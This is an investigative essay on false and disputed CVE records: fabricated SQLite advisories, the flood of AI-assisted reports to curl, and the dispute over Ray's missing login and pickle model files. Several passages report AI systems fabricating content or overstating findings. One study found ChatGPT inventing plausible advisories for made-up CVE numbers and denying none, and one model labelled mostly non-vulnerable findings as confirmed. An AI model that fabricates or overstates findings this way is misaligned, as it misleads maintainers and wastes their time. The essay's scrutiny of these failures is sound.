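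Red Hat's score of 10.0 differed from CISA's 9.8 only on whether the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component. OSV later displayed a score of 7.5 without naming its source. That score assumed a difficult attack by someone who already had an account. Even for a real flaw, 9.8 would have been debatable, because the attacker would have needed a way to run SQL of their choosing. SQLite's page on CVEs argues that anyone who can do that can already halt a service with valid SQL.

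### What JFrog checked

JFrog's researchers downloaded the official source code for SQLite versions 3.41.0, 3.51.2 and 3.51.3 and compared it with the advisories' claims. They built SQLite from that code in isolated containers so that nothing else on their computers could affect the result. They then ran each advisory's SQL exactly as supplied, using AddressSanitizer to detect memory errors. This tool adds checks to a program as it is built and stops the program when it uses memory it has already released, even if the error would otherwise go unnoticed. Finally, they compared the product and version data in the NVD and GitHub's advisory feed.

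According to the advisory for CVE-2026-51302, `sqlite3ReleaseTempReg()` released a piece of memory that `exprComputeOperands()` then used. Berger looked for `exprComputeOperands()` in SQLite 3.41.0 and didn't find it, because SQLite's developers didn't add it until mid-2025.

That finding shows that the version number is wrong, but newer code could still contain a real flaw. Khartskhaev suspected something similar of the record he examined, whose line numbers matched the latest release. If CVE-2026-51302 described a real flaw in new code but listed an old version, it would be a distorted record rather than a false alarm.

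The first function rules this out more convincingly. While SQLite runs a query, it keeps intermediate values in numbered slots called registers. `sqlite3ReleaseTempReg()` adds the number of a slot the query no longer needs to a list of numbers available for reuse. It doesn't release any memory, so it leaves no released memory for a later function to misuse. When JFrog ran the supplied query, it finished without a crash, which is consistent with this reading.

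Berger's results for all six records are below.

| Record | Score | Claim | What the source code contained | Result of the supplied SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302 | 9.8 | `exprComputeOperands()` uses released memory | No such function in 3.41.0 | Ran without a crash |
| CVE-2026-51303 | 9.8 | Deleting a list leaves stale references; fixed in 3.51.3 | The supposedly repaired file is identical in 3.51.2 and 3.51.3 | Invalid SQL |
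| CVE-2026-51300 | 9.1 | A pointer is left uncleared at lines 1012 and 1026 | A comment and an unrelated memory allocation at those lines | Ran and gave the expected output |
| CVE-2026-51297 | 8.8 | `jsonBlobEdit()` uses released memory | No such function in 3.41.0 | Stopped at malformed JSON |
| CVE-2026-51296 | 7.5 | Memory released at line 3555 is used at line 3575 | The file has 2,706 lines in 3.41.0 | Stopped while reading the JSON |
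| CVE-2026-51304 | 7.5 | A sorting list is read after its release | The code clears the pointer immediately after the release | Ran and gave sorted results |

Three of the six inputs never reached the code they were supposed to attack. Those runs show that the reporter's evidence was worthless, but they can't show that the code is sound. The case against these records depends on reading the source, which Khartskhaev did independently for CVE-2026-51296. He also checked the newer code and found that the function exits immediately each time it frees memory, before it could use that memory again.

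JFrog sells security products and benefits from attention to bad records, but anyone can repeat its work with the same public versions and inputs. Berger says a broader audit found that 54 of the 55 advisories were completely fabricated and one described a real bug with unverified details. That claim is harder to check because he doesn't explain how JFrog tested the other 49 or identify the real bug. Coopersmith wrote that MITRE "seems to have rejected the whole lot". If it did, and the real bug had a record, the rejection may lead people to believe that the bug doesn't exist.

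Another of Berger's arguments against the records is weak. They were missing from SQLite's official page, which he calls a gold standard, but some were only days old, and SQLite's developers say they don't write CVEs. When Fish (2020) asked about several CVE numbers in *When will/were recent "sqlite3 new security issues CVEs" be addressed?*, Hipp replied that the project didn't track them because they contained so little information.

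### Who wrote the advisories

JFrog ran the advisories through GPTZero, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, and GPTZero flagged them as AI-generated. This is weak evidence, because security advisories are formulaic even when people write them, and Berger doesn't report how often GPTZero flags genuine ones. According to the published description of CVE-2026-51302, SQLite "has a use-after-free vulnerability exists in" its evaluation logic. This error looks more like human editing than a chatbot's usual prose. The precise references to irrelevant lines suggest a language model, but a careless person could have produced some of them by reading the wrong version.

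AI authorship alone wouldn't have made the reports false. The blogger Vivian Voss, drawing on SQLite's release notes, describes a rush of AI-assisted bug reports after the release of version 3.53.0 in April 2026. Fixes for bugs AI had found made up most of a later release, 3.53.4. A rule against AI-written reports would have blocked the July fabrications, but also many reports that led to fixes.

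Nobody has publicly established who ran the account or why. The Next Web writes that someone is "seeding" the list of known bugs, which suggests a plan, but the advisories could also have come from a person who trusted a chatbot and wanted CVE numbers to list on a CV. No one has shown that an attacker exploited the confusion. The case is poor evidence of deliberate tampering, but it shows that someone with bad intentions could have done the same.

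### Why the records got through

Hipp blamed MITRE, which he said accepts a CVE from anybody without validation. "But boy do they require validation to get one taken down!" he complained. On 4 August he added that MITRE had never tried to contact SQLite's developers. The CNA rules now in force advise such contact but do not require it. He thought the records were withdrawn only because other organisations had complained.

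The records name MITRE as the assigner, so it acted as the CNA, both issuing the CVE numbers and deciding to publish the records. One participant in the forum discussion defended MITRE as a librarian that catalogues other people's claims, which doesn't fit this case. Security.NL also obscured MITRE's role by reporting that some CNA had issued the number and that MITRE had then included it without further checks.

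Hipp's charge that MITRE did no validation may go too far, since its policy calls for some assessment of the evidence. But any assessment it made here did not catch that a function was missing from the stated version. MITRE also left the vendor, product and version fields of CVE-2026-51302 as "n/a", according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026). Another forum participant said MITRE often does this, which leaves others to work out which product a record concerns.

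Coopersmith looked at the same events from the position of a CNA that assigns CVE numbers to flaws in other people's code. He wrote that such CNAs work on an honour system, trusting requesters to have verified what they submit, and often lack the money, software or equipment to repeat the tests. These limits explain a good deal about CVE in general, but lack of access can't explain the SQLite records, because SQLite is free, public and easy to build. Lack of time or money might, given how many requests MITRE receives.

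The two explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies. Coopersmith's would lead to more funding for CNAs or stricter demands on people who submit reports. Hipp's would lead to a simpler step, emailing the software's maker before publication. SQLite's developers know the code better than any outside analyst, and Khartskhaev needed only part of a working day to dismiss two records. Some emails would go unanswered, since maintainers are also short of time. Hipp could also have sought control over SQLite's CVE numbers by making the project a CNA, but when a forum member sent him the instructions, he said he already had enough process in his life.

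A simple program that downloads the stated version and looks for the named function and line would also have stopped CVE-2026-51302, CVE-2026-51297 and CVE-2026-51296. It would probably have passed CVE-2026-51300, whose function and line numbers were real but unrelated. A requester could also learn to get past the check by naming the right version. The check works only for public source code, and it would mostly save reviewers time on the clumsiest reports.

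*False CVE in Overwhelmed Verification System*, by the Swedish security company Truesec, blames the flood of AI-written reports, staff cuts at CISA and the lack of anyone with overall responsibility for verification. The last explanation seems right, because MITRE, CISA, Red Hat and the Dutch centre each added or repeated information, and each could assume that an earlier organisation had checked the code. Staff cuts are a less convincing cause, because neither CISA nor the NVD tests the software when adding to a record. Berger overlooks this too when he describes the NVD before 2024 as a safety net that validated incoming records.

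### Copies that outlasted the rejection

MITRE could change its own records in minutes, but it could not control the copies in other databases. OSV's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) was last modified on 1 August, the day after the rejection, and still described the flaw as real, with no sign that the record had been withdrawn. OpenCVE showed the rejection notice beside a rating of "10.0 Critical". CISA's score of 9.8 was gone, but Red Hat's older score remained. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-51268* (2026) also showed a withdrawal notice beside a score of 9.8.

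Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51300* states that the company's own analysis found its products unaffected and that SQLite considers the record fictitious. The page still begins by saying that "a flaw was found in SQLite". For another record in the batch, CIRCL's *CVE-2026-51304 (GCVE-0-2026-51304)* (2026) reproduces a summary of Red Hat's data from 4 August that counts one product as affected and four as fixed.

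The Dutch centre withdrew its warning on 3 August. NCSC-NL's *NCSC-2026-0268* (2026) showed the original text crossed out and explained that a language model had very probably hallucinated the vulnerability. But the file's machine-readable section still listed SQLite as affected, with a score of 10.0, so a program that read only those fields would have missed the correction.

### Would a reader or a chatbot notice?

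The people who caught the fake SQLite records in July had looked at the source code. Organisations that worked from the descriptions tended to pass the fakes on. A chatbot that sees only a CVE number is in a worse position than either to spot a fake, as *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations* (Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues, 2025) found with ChatGPT.

The researchers collected 100 real CVE numbers from GitHub's advisory database and made up 100 more, checking that the NVD didn't contain them. They asked ChatGPT for a title, affected product, severity, weakness type, date and description for each. It produced a plausible advisory for 97% of the invented numbers and 96% of the real ones. When they asked whether the invented numbers were real or fake, it identified none of them as fake.

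Of the advisories ChatGPT wrote for real CVE numbers, 95% were totally different from the originals, so it was mostly inventing whether the CVE number was real or invented. The researchers also gave it the advisories it had written for invented numbers and asked which CVE each one described. In 10% of cases it answered with a number that exists, which would attach a made-up flaw to a real record.

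A single evaluator judged plausibility in the study and counted a text as reliable if someone might believe it, so the 97% doesn't measure how many security professionals would be fooled. The template required ChatGPT to return only the labelled fields, which left no room to express doubt. The tests ran between April and June 2024 on a model that is now old and couldn't look up a number.

A lookup tool would fix much of what went wrong in that experiment, but would have made things worse in the SQLite case because the July numbers were real entries in the CVE system. Between 27 and 31 July, a chatbot that searched the NVD for CVE-2026-51302 would have found an official page with a detailed description, and soon a critical score. It would have needed SQLite's source code and a reason to doubt the record to recognise the fake.

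Berger warns that an AI agent assigned to repair such a flaw might search for the missing function, then alter working code to fix a nonexistent problem. He doesn't report a case of this happening. He also told The Next Web that checking a convincing fake is as much work as ever, even though making one now takes almost no effort.

The second half of that comparison may already be out of date. According to Hipp, the Linux company SUSE ran many of the July records through Claude, Anthropic's model, which classified them as fabricated. This is encouraging, but the account is second-hand, and Hipp doesn't say how many records SUSE tried, whether Claude could read the source code, or whether the sample included any genuine flaws. If the sample had no genuine flaws, a model that labelled every record fabricated would have done just as well.

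## curl: AI-written reports and a project that controls its own records

Hipp declined to control SQLite's CVE numbers because he didn't want the extra process. Daniel Stenberg's file-transfer tool curl has an estimated thirty billion installations. Its developers accepted the extra process and took control of curl's CVE numbers in January 2024, shortly after they failed to get a record they considered false removed.

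### An old bug with a severe score

Stenberg (2023), in *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs*, traces the record back to July 2019, when Jason Lee reported an overflow in curl's `--retry-delay` option. The option sets how many seconds curl waits before it retries a failed transfer, and curl multiplies the number by 1,000 to get milliseconds. If the result is too big for the space curl has for it, it wraps around to a small number. A user who asked for a delay of 18,446,744,073,709,552 seconds, or about 585 million years, would get 384 milliseconds. (Stenberg wrote 384 seconds, and a reader corrected the unit.)

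Stenberg told Lee that this was a bug but not a security problem. He fixed it within two days, and the fix went out that September.

A CVE record for the same bug appeared on 22 August 2023. The requester was anonymous and hadn't told curl's developers, who found out three days later from a message to their mailing list. By then the NVD had given the bug a score of 9.8. Stenberg recounts in *Bogus CVE follow-ups* (2023) that when he complained, the NVD's staff replied that information had been "particularly sparse" and that their policy in such cases was to assume the worst. This policy makes the NVD less likely to understate a real flaw, but it also gives the vaguest records some of the highest scores. In this case the record linked to curl's fix, so an analyst could have looked at the code.

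Stenberg asked MITRE to reject the record, and MITRE refused on 29 August. curl's *Bogus report filed by anonymous* (2023) reproduces the reply, in which MITRE argued that the overflow could cause a denial of service because curl might retry much more often than the user had requested. This argument is weak because anyone able to set the delay could set it to one second and get nearly the same effect without an overflow. MITRE did mark the record as disputed.

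The NVD was more flexible and proposed a score of 3.3. It now assumed that an attacker needed local access and an account, and could do only minor harm to availability. As evidence, it linked to Reddit discussions in which, as far as Stenberg knew, no curl developer had taken part. The case ended with a low score and a disputed record for an overflow that was real but not a vulnerability.

### What curl gained as a CNA

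That August, Stenberg wrote to curl's mailing list that several people had told him the only effective defence against such records was for curl to become a CNA. The project became one on 16 January 2024. Stenberg (2024) explained in *curl is a CNA* that this gave the project the first say over records for its own products, subject to appeal.

Two weeks later, CVE-2023-52071 appeared, another record that curl considered bogus. MITRE had issued the number in December, before curl had any say. In *[Daniel's week] February 9, 2024*, Stenberg wrote that he suspected someone had found an alarming description of a harmless code change. curl asked for a rejection through Red Hat, its Root. In *curl HTTP/3 security audit*, Stenberg (2024) quotes MITRE's first answer, that the issue deserved a number and that the reporter would probably dispute a rejection and confuse the public.

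MITRE nevertheless rejected the record by 23 February. Stenberg learned this from someone in a discussion thread, so it's hard to know why MITRE changed its mind. CNA status had at least given him an organisation that could take the matter further, whereas in 2023 he had used an online form and received unsigned replies.

### The end of the bug bounty

Being a CNA gave curl more control over which records appeared, but it did not reduce the number of reports the team had to read. curl had paid for vulnerability reports since April 2019 through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. By July 2025 the programme had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities, and Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, was considering whether to end it.

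About two reports were arriving each week. Only about 5% of that year's reports had identified genuine vulnerabilities, well below the share in earlier years. Stenberg judged about 20% to be "AI slop", meaning worthless text from a chatbot. The remaining three-quarters or so were wrong but not obviously AI-written, although he suspected AI in many of them too. Removing all the obvious slop would have raised the genuine share only to about 6%.

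In May 2025, Stenberg said that curl had yet to see a valid security report made with AI help and would instantly ban anyone who submitted slop, in a statement that appears on Simon Willison's weblog. By January 2026, he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to a Swedish news article quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. But the bounty was still attracting invalid security reports. In one week that month, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours, and although some described real bugs, none described a vulnerability, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*. The bounty ended on 31 January. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) describes this as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

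curl also left HackerOne but returned in March, without offering rewards. Reports then came in faster than before, and they were much better. A summary of Stenberg's April post, daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, puts the confirmed share at about 15–16% and notes that nearly every report showed signs of AI help. It would be easy to credit the end of the bounty, since people who only wanted money had lost their reason to write. Stenberg doesn't. Asked what curl had changed, he replied under his username, bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Maintainers of other large projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, described the same trend to him in an online poll, which fits his explanation better than one specific to curl.

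Stenberg's posts mostly give rates rather than yearly totals. In late May 2026, *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) reported more than one submission a day, double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. At that pace, curl would receive at least 365 reports in a year, which implies about 180 in 2025 and 70 to 90 in 2024. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as its bug bounty had produced in its first six years.

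### Hours per confirmed flaw

In 2025, each report occupied three or four of the seven members of curl's security team for 30 minutes to three hours each, a total of 1.5 to 12 person-hours. Dividing those figures by the share of reports that curl confirms gives the reviewing time per genuine vulnerability.

| Share confirmed | Reports per confirmed flaw | Hours, short reviews | Hours, long reviews |
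|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.7 | 10 | 80 |
| 10% | 10 | 15 | 120 |
| 5% | 20 | 30 | 240 |
| 2.5% | 40 | 60 | 480 |

In early 2025, when 5% of reports were confirmed as flaws, curl spent between 30 and 240 hours for each confirmed flaw. If that share had halved again, the time per flaw would have doubled. The usual time was probably closer to the low end, because Stenberg said a review took three hours only sometimes. Some of his colleagues had only about three hours a week for curl, so one long review could use up all of that time.

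The improvement in 2026 cut the reviewing time per flaw to about a third. But the number of reports rose from two a week to at least seven, so if each took as long as before, weekly reviewing time rose from 3–24 hours to 10–84 hours. The real increase may be larger, because the newer reports are longer and each genuine one requires someone to write a patch, find out when the bug first appeared and draft an advisory. Stenberg was working 50 hours a week before the surge, and in May he wrote that his wife had for the first time voiced concern about his hours. The team took a break that summer and delayed a release by two weeks.

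### More records without more danger?

Many people at the CVE Program's forum on 30 July 2026 described the same pressure, and some reported at least ten times as many submissions as before. Ken Williams of the software company Broadcom said organisations find a flaw themselves, then receive the same finding from outsiders months later and have to recognise it as a duplicate. Participants also said obvious slop was disappearing and reports now often looked professional even when they were wrong. Reviewers may need hours to dismiss a polished false report, instead of the minutes a badly written one can take.

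Much of this comes from a live poll, which is weak evidence. Respondents had chosen both to attend an event about AI-enabled discovery and to answer the poll, so those with a grievance were probably overrepresented. Nobody checked their estimates against records of their workload. The organisers called the poll a beta test and planned a broader survey. Answers also varied by job, with researchers tending to say that automation had helped them and open-source maintainers reporting little reduction in manual work.

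Two speakers from the security company Empirical Security were less alarmed. In a talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", Jerry Gamblin argued that CVE is a system for naming flaws and that a longer list doesn't mean a more dangerous world. More organisations now assign numbers, so flaws that once went unrecorded are now included. Only a small fraction of recorded flaws ever need urgent action, and he would rather measure how many flaws attackers use and how many get fixed. His colleague Ben Edwards looked for an effect of AI in how many records individual CNAs publish. He saw signs of recent growth but warned against drawing conclusions from anecdotes, since people still have to review a finding before it becomes a record.

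curl's experience mostly supports Gamblin on risk. In May, Stenberg wrote that every vulnerability found in the previous few years had been of low or medium severity, and that the last one rated high dated from October 2023. But Gamblin's argument doesn't make the reviewers' work any lighter, because the team has to investigate a report before it knows that the danger is small. In September 2026 one of the reports turned out to describe a serious flaw.

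### Checking by the sender

A company that runs its model on someone else's code can do some of the checking before it sends a report. The CVE Program's pilot for AI labs requires Anthropic and OpenAI to do this. Both companies have been involved in searches of curl's code, and curl has published its assessment of the results.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it considered too good at finding security flaws to release to the public. Someone with access ran it on about 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent Stenberg the report, which listed five findings that the model had labelled "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours' work, curl's team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Of the other four, three were behaviour that curl's documentation already described and one was an ordinary bug.

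An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits served as the human expert between OpenAI's model and the curl team. The engineer spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI and produced a list of 22 issues. By 12 June curl had confirmed one as a vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. The issues varied in severity and the team was still working through them, so these figures don't imply a failure rate of 21 in 22.

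The most complete figures come from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects which have signed up for it. On 5 November 2026 it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, most of them rated low. Each came with a write-up and a way to reproduce the problem, and many came with a patch. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the verdicts:

| curl's verdict | Findings | Share |
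|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all rated low | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The completely wrong finding had the matter backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the very vulnerability it warned about.

Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) pointed to something that needed fixing, and curl had dealt with 30 of those by the time Stenberg wrote. The findings were very good bug reports, but the share that counted as vulnerabilities was slightly below the spring's 15–16%. That comparison is unfair to Anthropic because curl had since become stricter about what it counted as a low-severity vulnerability.

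The gap between 91% and 11% shows the limits of the sender's own checks. A test that reproduces the problem can prove that curl misbehaves, but whether the misbehaviour is a vulnerability depends on what an attacker could gain from it and what the curl project promises its users. Many of the findings relied on odd combinations of options that real applications are unlikely to use, and curl's developers can judge that better than a model can.

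Good evidence from the sender saves a great deal of time when the flaw is serious. On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic, using the same scanner, reported a use-after-free in the way curl uploads data over HTTP/2, a version of the web's main protocol. A malicious server could interrupt the upload and get its own data into the freed memory. In the worst case it could run code on the user's computer, though a crash was much more likely. The report included a complete environment for reproducing the attack, and curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours. They rated its severity high and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

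Findings from the company AISLE have led to 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than those of any other person or group. Its engineers check what its AI tools find before working through the results with the curl project. Stenberg now rejects calls to "ignore the slop", because ignoring a real vulnerability over how someone found it would leave users exposed.

### A maker that numbers its own flaws

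curl has coped with the flood partly by changing its own rules. Since 26 October 2026 it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly on GitHub, and it handles only high and critical ones in private. Stenberg hopes that outsiders will help to assess and fix them. He admits that attackers get a slightly longer opportunity as well. They can read about a flaw as soon as someone posts it, but curl publishes the CVE record, on which scanners depend, only with the release that contains the fix, perhaps several weeks later.

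The team also considered dismissing every low-severity report, but decided against it because another CNA could still assign CVE numbers on appeal. Instead, curl is gradually raising the threshold for what counts as low severity, and Stenberg intends to reject more claims on the ground that they don't hurt any users. He may well be right about most of them, but he is also an exhausted maintainer, and each refusal means one less advisory to write. The number of curl records could therefore fall in 2027 even if the software is no safer.

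Other parts of curl's policy could lead users to believe wrongly that they are safe. The team closes reports of low- or medium-severity flaws that affect only releases more than three years old, because it doesn't have time for them. Some old televisions and printers may still run those releases. The policy also generally excludes crashes caused by a malicious server, because applications should be able to survive a crash. That reasoning is defensible for a web browser that can restart, but someone whose medical device depends on curl might disagree.

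When Stenberg complained about CVE-2020-19909 in 2023, one reader replied that if only maintainers could file CVEs, many would never have been filed, because vendors would try to hide their flaws. Stenberg described the system as designed to protect honest reporters from dishonest makers, and that design explains much of his frustration. MITRE kept a false record partly because its process doesn't let a maker's denial settle the matter. If it did, curl could have removed CVE-2020-19909 quickly, but any company could also have removed records of real flaws.

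Other people can examine curl's refusals, which makes them easier to trust. The project publishes every report, valid or not, after dealing with it, and its source code is public. Anyone can read the 36 findings that curl called ordinary bugs, run the tests and argue for a different verdict. If a maker kept its code and reports private, it could refuse the same 36 findings, and only the person who sent them would know there was anything to appeal.

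## Ray and model files: when the maker says the danger is intended

curl's developers turn down reports when a bug seems unlikely to hurt anyone. In November 2023 Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, turned one down because Ray was doing what it was designed to do. This time the behaviour did hurt people, and attackers had probably begun using it that September.

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work, such as training a model too large for one computer, over a group of machines known as a cluster. Engineers submit jobs through an interface on the cluster's web dashboard. A job can be a Python program or an ordinary system command, and Ray runs it on the cluster's machines. In 2023 the interface didn't require a password, so anyone who could reach the dashboard over a network could submit a job, including anyone on the internet if the dashboard was public.

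### Bug or design?

The security company Bishop Fox reported flaws in Ray to Anyscale in August 2023, according to Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads* (2023). Other researchers also reported flaws, and the reports led to five CVE records. The record for the missing login, MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), appeared on 28 November.

Anyscale replied two days later in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). It had fixed the other four bugs but didn't consider the missing login "a vulnerability, or even a bug". Ray exists to run code on remote machines, so anyone who can reach the dashboard is meant to be able to run anything. Protection has to come from outside the cluster, for example a firewall. Anyscale also feared that a login would provide a "facade of security" and tempt users to neglect the firewall. It accepted that reasonable people could disagree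 and promised to add a login in a future release as an extra layer.

This position is coherent because every system that runs jobs has to treat some users as trusted, and Ray's documentation told users to keep untrusted machines away from the cluster. Red Hat later built a "controlled network environment" for Ray into its OpenShift AI platform, which enforces this isolation by default. A missing login is much less dangerous for a company that runs Ray this way.

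But an official Ray deployment guide encouraged people to make the dashboard available on every network interface, as Oligo Security, a company that sells software for monitoring programs as they run, pointed out. Oligo also wrote that the dashboard "always" listens this way. That seems too strong, because Anyscale later advised users to look for this setting and remove it. Still, many engineers copy such settings without studying them, and the industry experts Oligo consulted didn't know that the job interface existed.

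The two sides mostly agreed about what Ray did but disagreed about whether to judge it by the network Anyscale had in mind or by the networks on which people ran it. MITRE kept the record, added a note with Anyscale's position and tagged the record as disputed. The tag doesn't mean that the CVE Program decided who was right.

### How the record dropped out of view

In March 2024 Oligo reported that attackers were using the job interface to take over clusters. It named the campaign ShadowRay because the dispute had hidden the flaw. OSV, which supplies data to many scanners, had no entry for the flaw, and Oligo wrote that many scanners ignored disputed records. The Record, a news site, repeated that the flaw was missing from several databases, but OSV is the only database Oligo named. Oligo didn't name any scanners, and it had a commercial interest in showing that ordinary scanners miss vulnerabilities.

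GitHub's data give the claim some independent support. OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023) shows that GitHub published an advisory on 28 November 2023 but reviewed it only on 30 September 2025. GitHub's automatic alerts cover only reviewed advisories, so a project that relied on these alerts would not have been warned for 22 months. The dispute may not have caused this delay, since GitHub leaves many advisories unreviewed.

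The result was a false all-clear, although everyone seems to have followed the rules. Anyscale had explained its reasons and told users to isolate their clusters, and MITRE had recorded both positions. The makers of databases and scanners were free to leave out disputed records, and they had a sensible reason to, since the harmless overflow in curl's `--retry-delay` option also had a disputed record, with an initial score of 9.8. A scanner that ignored disputed records would have avoided that false alarm but missed the danger in Ray.

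An alert might have been of limited help, because it would have gone to every company with an affected version of Ray, whether its dashboard was open to the internet or behind a firewall, and there was no fixed version to install. Companies needed to know whether strangers could reach their clusters. *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024) describes a tool that Anyscale released on 27 March to check this. The tool has an outside server try to connect to the ports that Ray uses. It can miss an opening if a firewall redirects traffic from another port, and it can't determine whether the program that answers is Ray. Even so, it suits this danger better than comparing version numbers.

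### Counting exposed clusters

The attackers mostly used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, but they could also find passwords, database credentials and keys to other online services. Oligo's earliest evidence dates from 5 September 2023, twelve weeks before the CVE record appeared, so the first victims could not have learned of the danger from any registry. The *ShadowRay* entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods, also dates the campaign from that September, but it relies on the security researchers' account.

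Estimates of the scale differ enormously:

| Who counted | When | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oligo Security | March 2024 | Clusters it found compromised | Hundreds, with thousands of servers |
| Censys | 28 March 2024 | Hosts with a Ray dashboard visible in its internet scans | 315 |
| Lumelsky and Elbaz | November 2025 | Ray servers visible through the search engine Shodan | Over 200,000 |

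Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted 315 dashboards that anyone could reach. The company couldn't determine their versions and didn't count break-ins. One dashboard may control many machines, so hundreds of compromised clusters could contain thousands of servers. But Oligo also described thousands of servers as publicly exposed, which is hard to reconcile with Censys' count.

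Oligo estimated that the machines that might have been compromised were worth almost a billion dollars. It put the top price for renting one at $858,480 a year, so reaching a billion would take about 1,165 machines, each rented at that price for a full year. The estimate is therefore better read as an upper limit on the value of the computing power than as a measure of losses.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), a report from Oligo, describes a second campaign by different attackers, whose software spread from one exposed cluster to another, perhaps since September 2024. The report puts the number of exposed servers at more than 230,000 in one place and over 200,000 in another. It describes the increase as tenfold, which would imply about 20,000 servers in 2024, but its text gives only a few thousand for that year. Some of the servers were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up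 to attract attackers. Oligo had confirmed only "a portion" as vulnerable or compromised, so 200,000 is not a count of victims.

### A login, and two more records

Anyscale added a login to Ray in version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, almost exactly two years after promising one. Each machine and user must present a token, which is a shared secret. Writing for Anyscale in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, Saglam (2025) acknowledged that authentication had been a "missing layer" in Ray's security. He described the login as "opt-out", but users had to turn it on.

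That same day, the security company VulnCheck published a new CVE record about the login being off by default. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) shows that VulnCheck had withdrawn the record by 2 December, at MITRE's request and under the dispute policy. According to the notice, the record did not identify a valid vulnerability under "the vendor's product security model" and conflicted with CVE-2023-48022.

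The second reason, duplication, would have been enough to withdraw VulnCheck's record. The first, Ray's security model, applies almost as well to the older record, CVE-2023-48022, but there Anyscale's argument led only to an added note. If the model means that a missing login isn't a vulnerability, it is hard to see why CVE-2023-48022 should remain published. If users' actual networks matter more than the model, VulnCheck's record was a duplicate but not invalid.

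Anyscale does accept that some attacks through the job interface exploit vulnerabilities. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, describes a flaw that let a malicious web page send commands through the browser to Ray on a developer's laptop. The commands ran through the same interface as in ShadowRay, but this attack got past Ray's protection against such requests, which Anyscale had undertaken to provide. Ray 2.52.0 fixed the flaw. CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026 and gave federal agencies three days to act.

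MITRE last changed the older record on 17 December 2025 to mention the optional token, and NVD's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) displays the word "Disputed" near the top. CISA, which contributed the score of 9.8, still lists only a proof of concept for the flaw. That entry dates from 29 March 2024, just after Oligo had reported real attacks. CISA also classified the flaw as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests for them, although the problem is a missing login.

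The version data could also mislead a company into thinking it is safe. GitHub's advisory covers every release up to 2.49.2, while the CVE description names only 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. A scanner that relied on either source would not alert a company running 2.51, even though Ray had no token login until 2.52.

The record is now easier to find. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) rates the issue critical and has a field marking it as disputed, which a scanner can use to display a warning or hide the record. GitLab's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), from the database behind its dependency scanner, includes Anyscale's objection. Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022* calls the issue critical and explains the dispute. AVID (2026), a database of AI failures, also lists it. These companies chose differently from the makers of the scanners Oligo described.

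Anyscale is turning the login on by default in stages. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 does this for clusters on a single machine and version 2.61 does it for all clusters. Users can still turn the login off, but according to the development documentation, Ray then logs a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster's ports can run code on it.

### Loading a stranger's model

The same argument arises on a larger scale with model files. Many PyTorch models use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding those objects, which can include a call to almost any Python function. Someone who loads a malicious file may run an attacker's commands before even using the model. Pickle works this way by design, unlike Quillnet's overflow, which was a coding mistake, and Python's documentation warns people not to load files they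 don't trust.

The security policies of PyTorch and TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, both compare running an untrusted model to running untrusted code. On this view, a malicious model is not evidence of a flaw in PyTorch, just as a malicious program is not evidence of a flaw in Windows. The weakness of the comparison is that people usually know when they are starting a program, but many think of a model as data. The PyTorch function that opens a model is called `load`, a name that does not suggest running code.

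CVE-2024-48063, a PyTorch record from October 2024, is disputed by several parties who say the behaviour it describes is intended in distributed computing. It concerns RemoteModule, a feature that lets one machine use part of a model running on another. The machines exchange pickled objects, so one can run code on the other. PyTorch's policy reserves such features for internal communication on trusted networks, much as Anyscale does with Ray. The opposing argument is that an attacker who breaks into one machine can then take over its neighbours, and a firewall around the whole group wouldn't prevent this.

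PyTorch, by contrast, treated CVE-2025-32434 as a flaw. Its `load` function has a setting, `weights_only`, that is meant to load a model's numbers and block arbitrary code. In April 2025 the project announced that a malicious file could run code even with this setting on, and that version 2.6 had fixed the flaw. Because PyTorch had promised this protection, there was no need to argue about whether the behavior was intended.

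### Labels in place of CVE numbers

A malicious model on a hub, a site where people share models, doesn't normally get a CVE number, because the danger is in one uploaded file, not in a product that needs a fix. The hub can remove the file or put a warning on it. Hugging Face, the largest hub, checks uploads with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, and with a scanner that lists the functions a pickle file would call. Security companies including Protect AI and JFrog provide additional scan results. Visitors see labels on individual files, and the scanners sometimes disagree about the same file.

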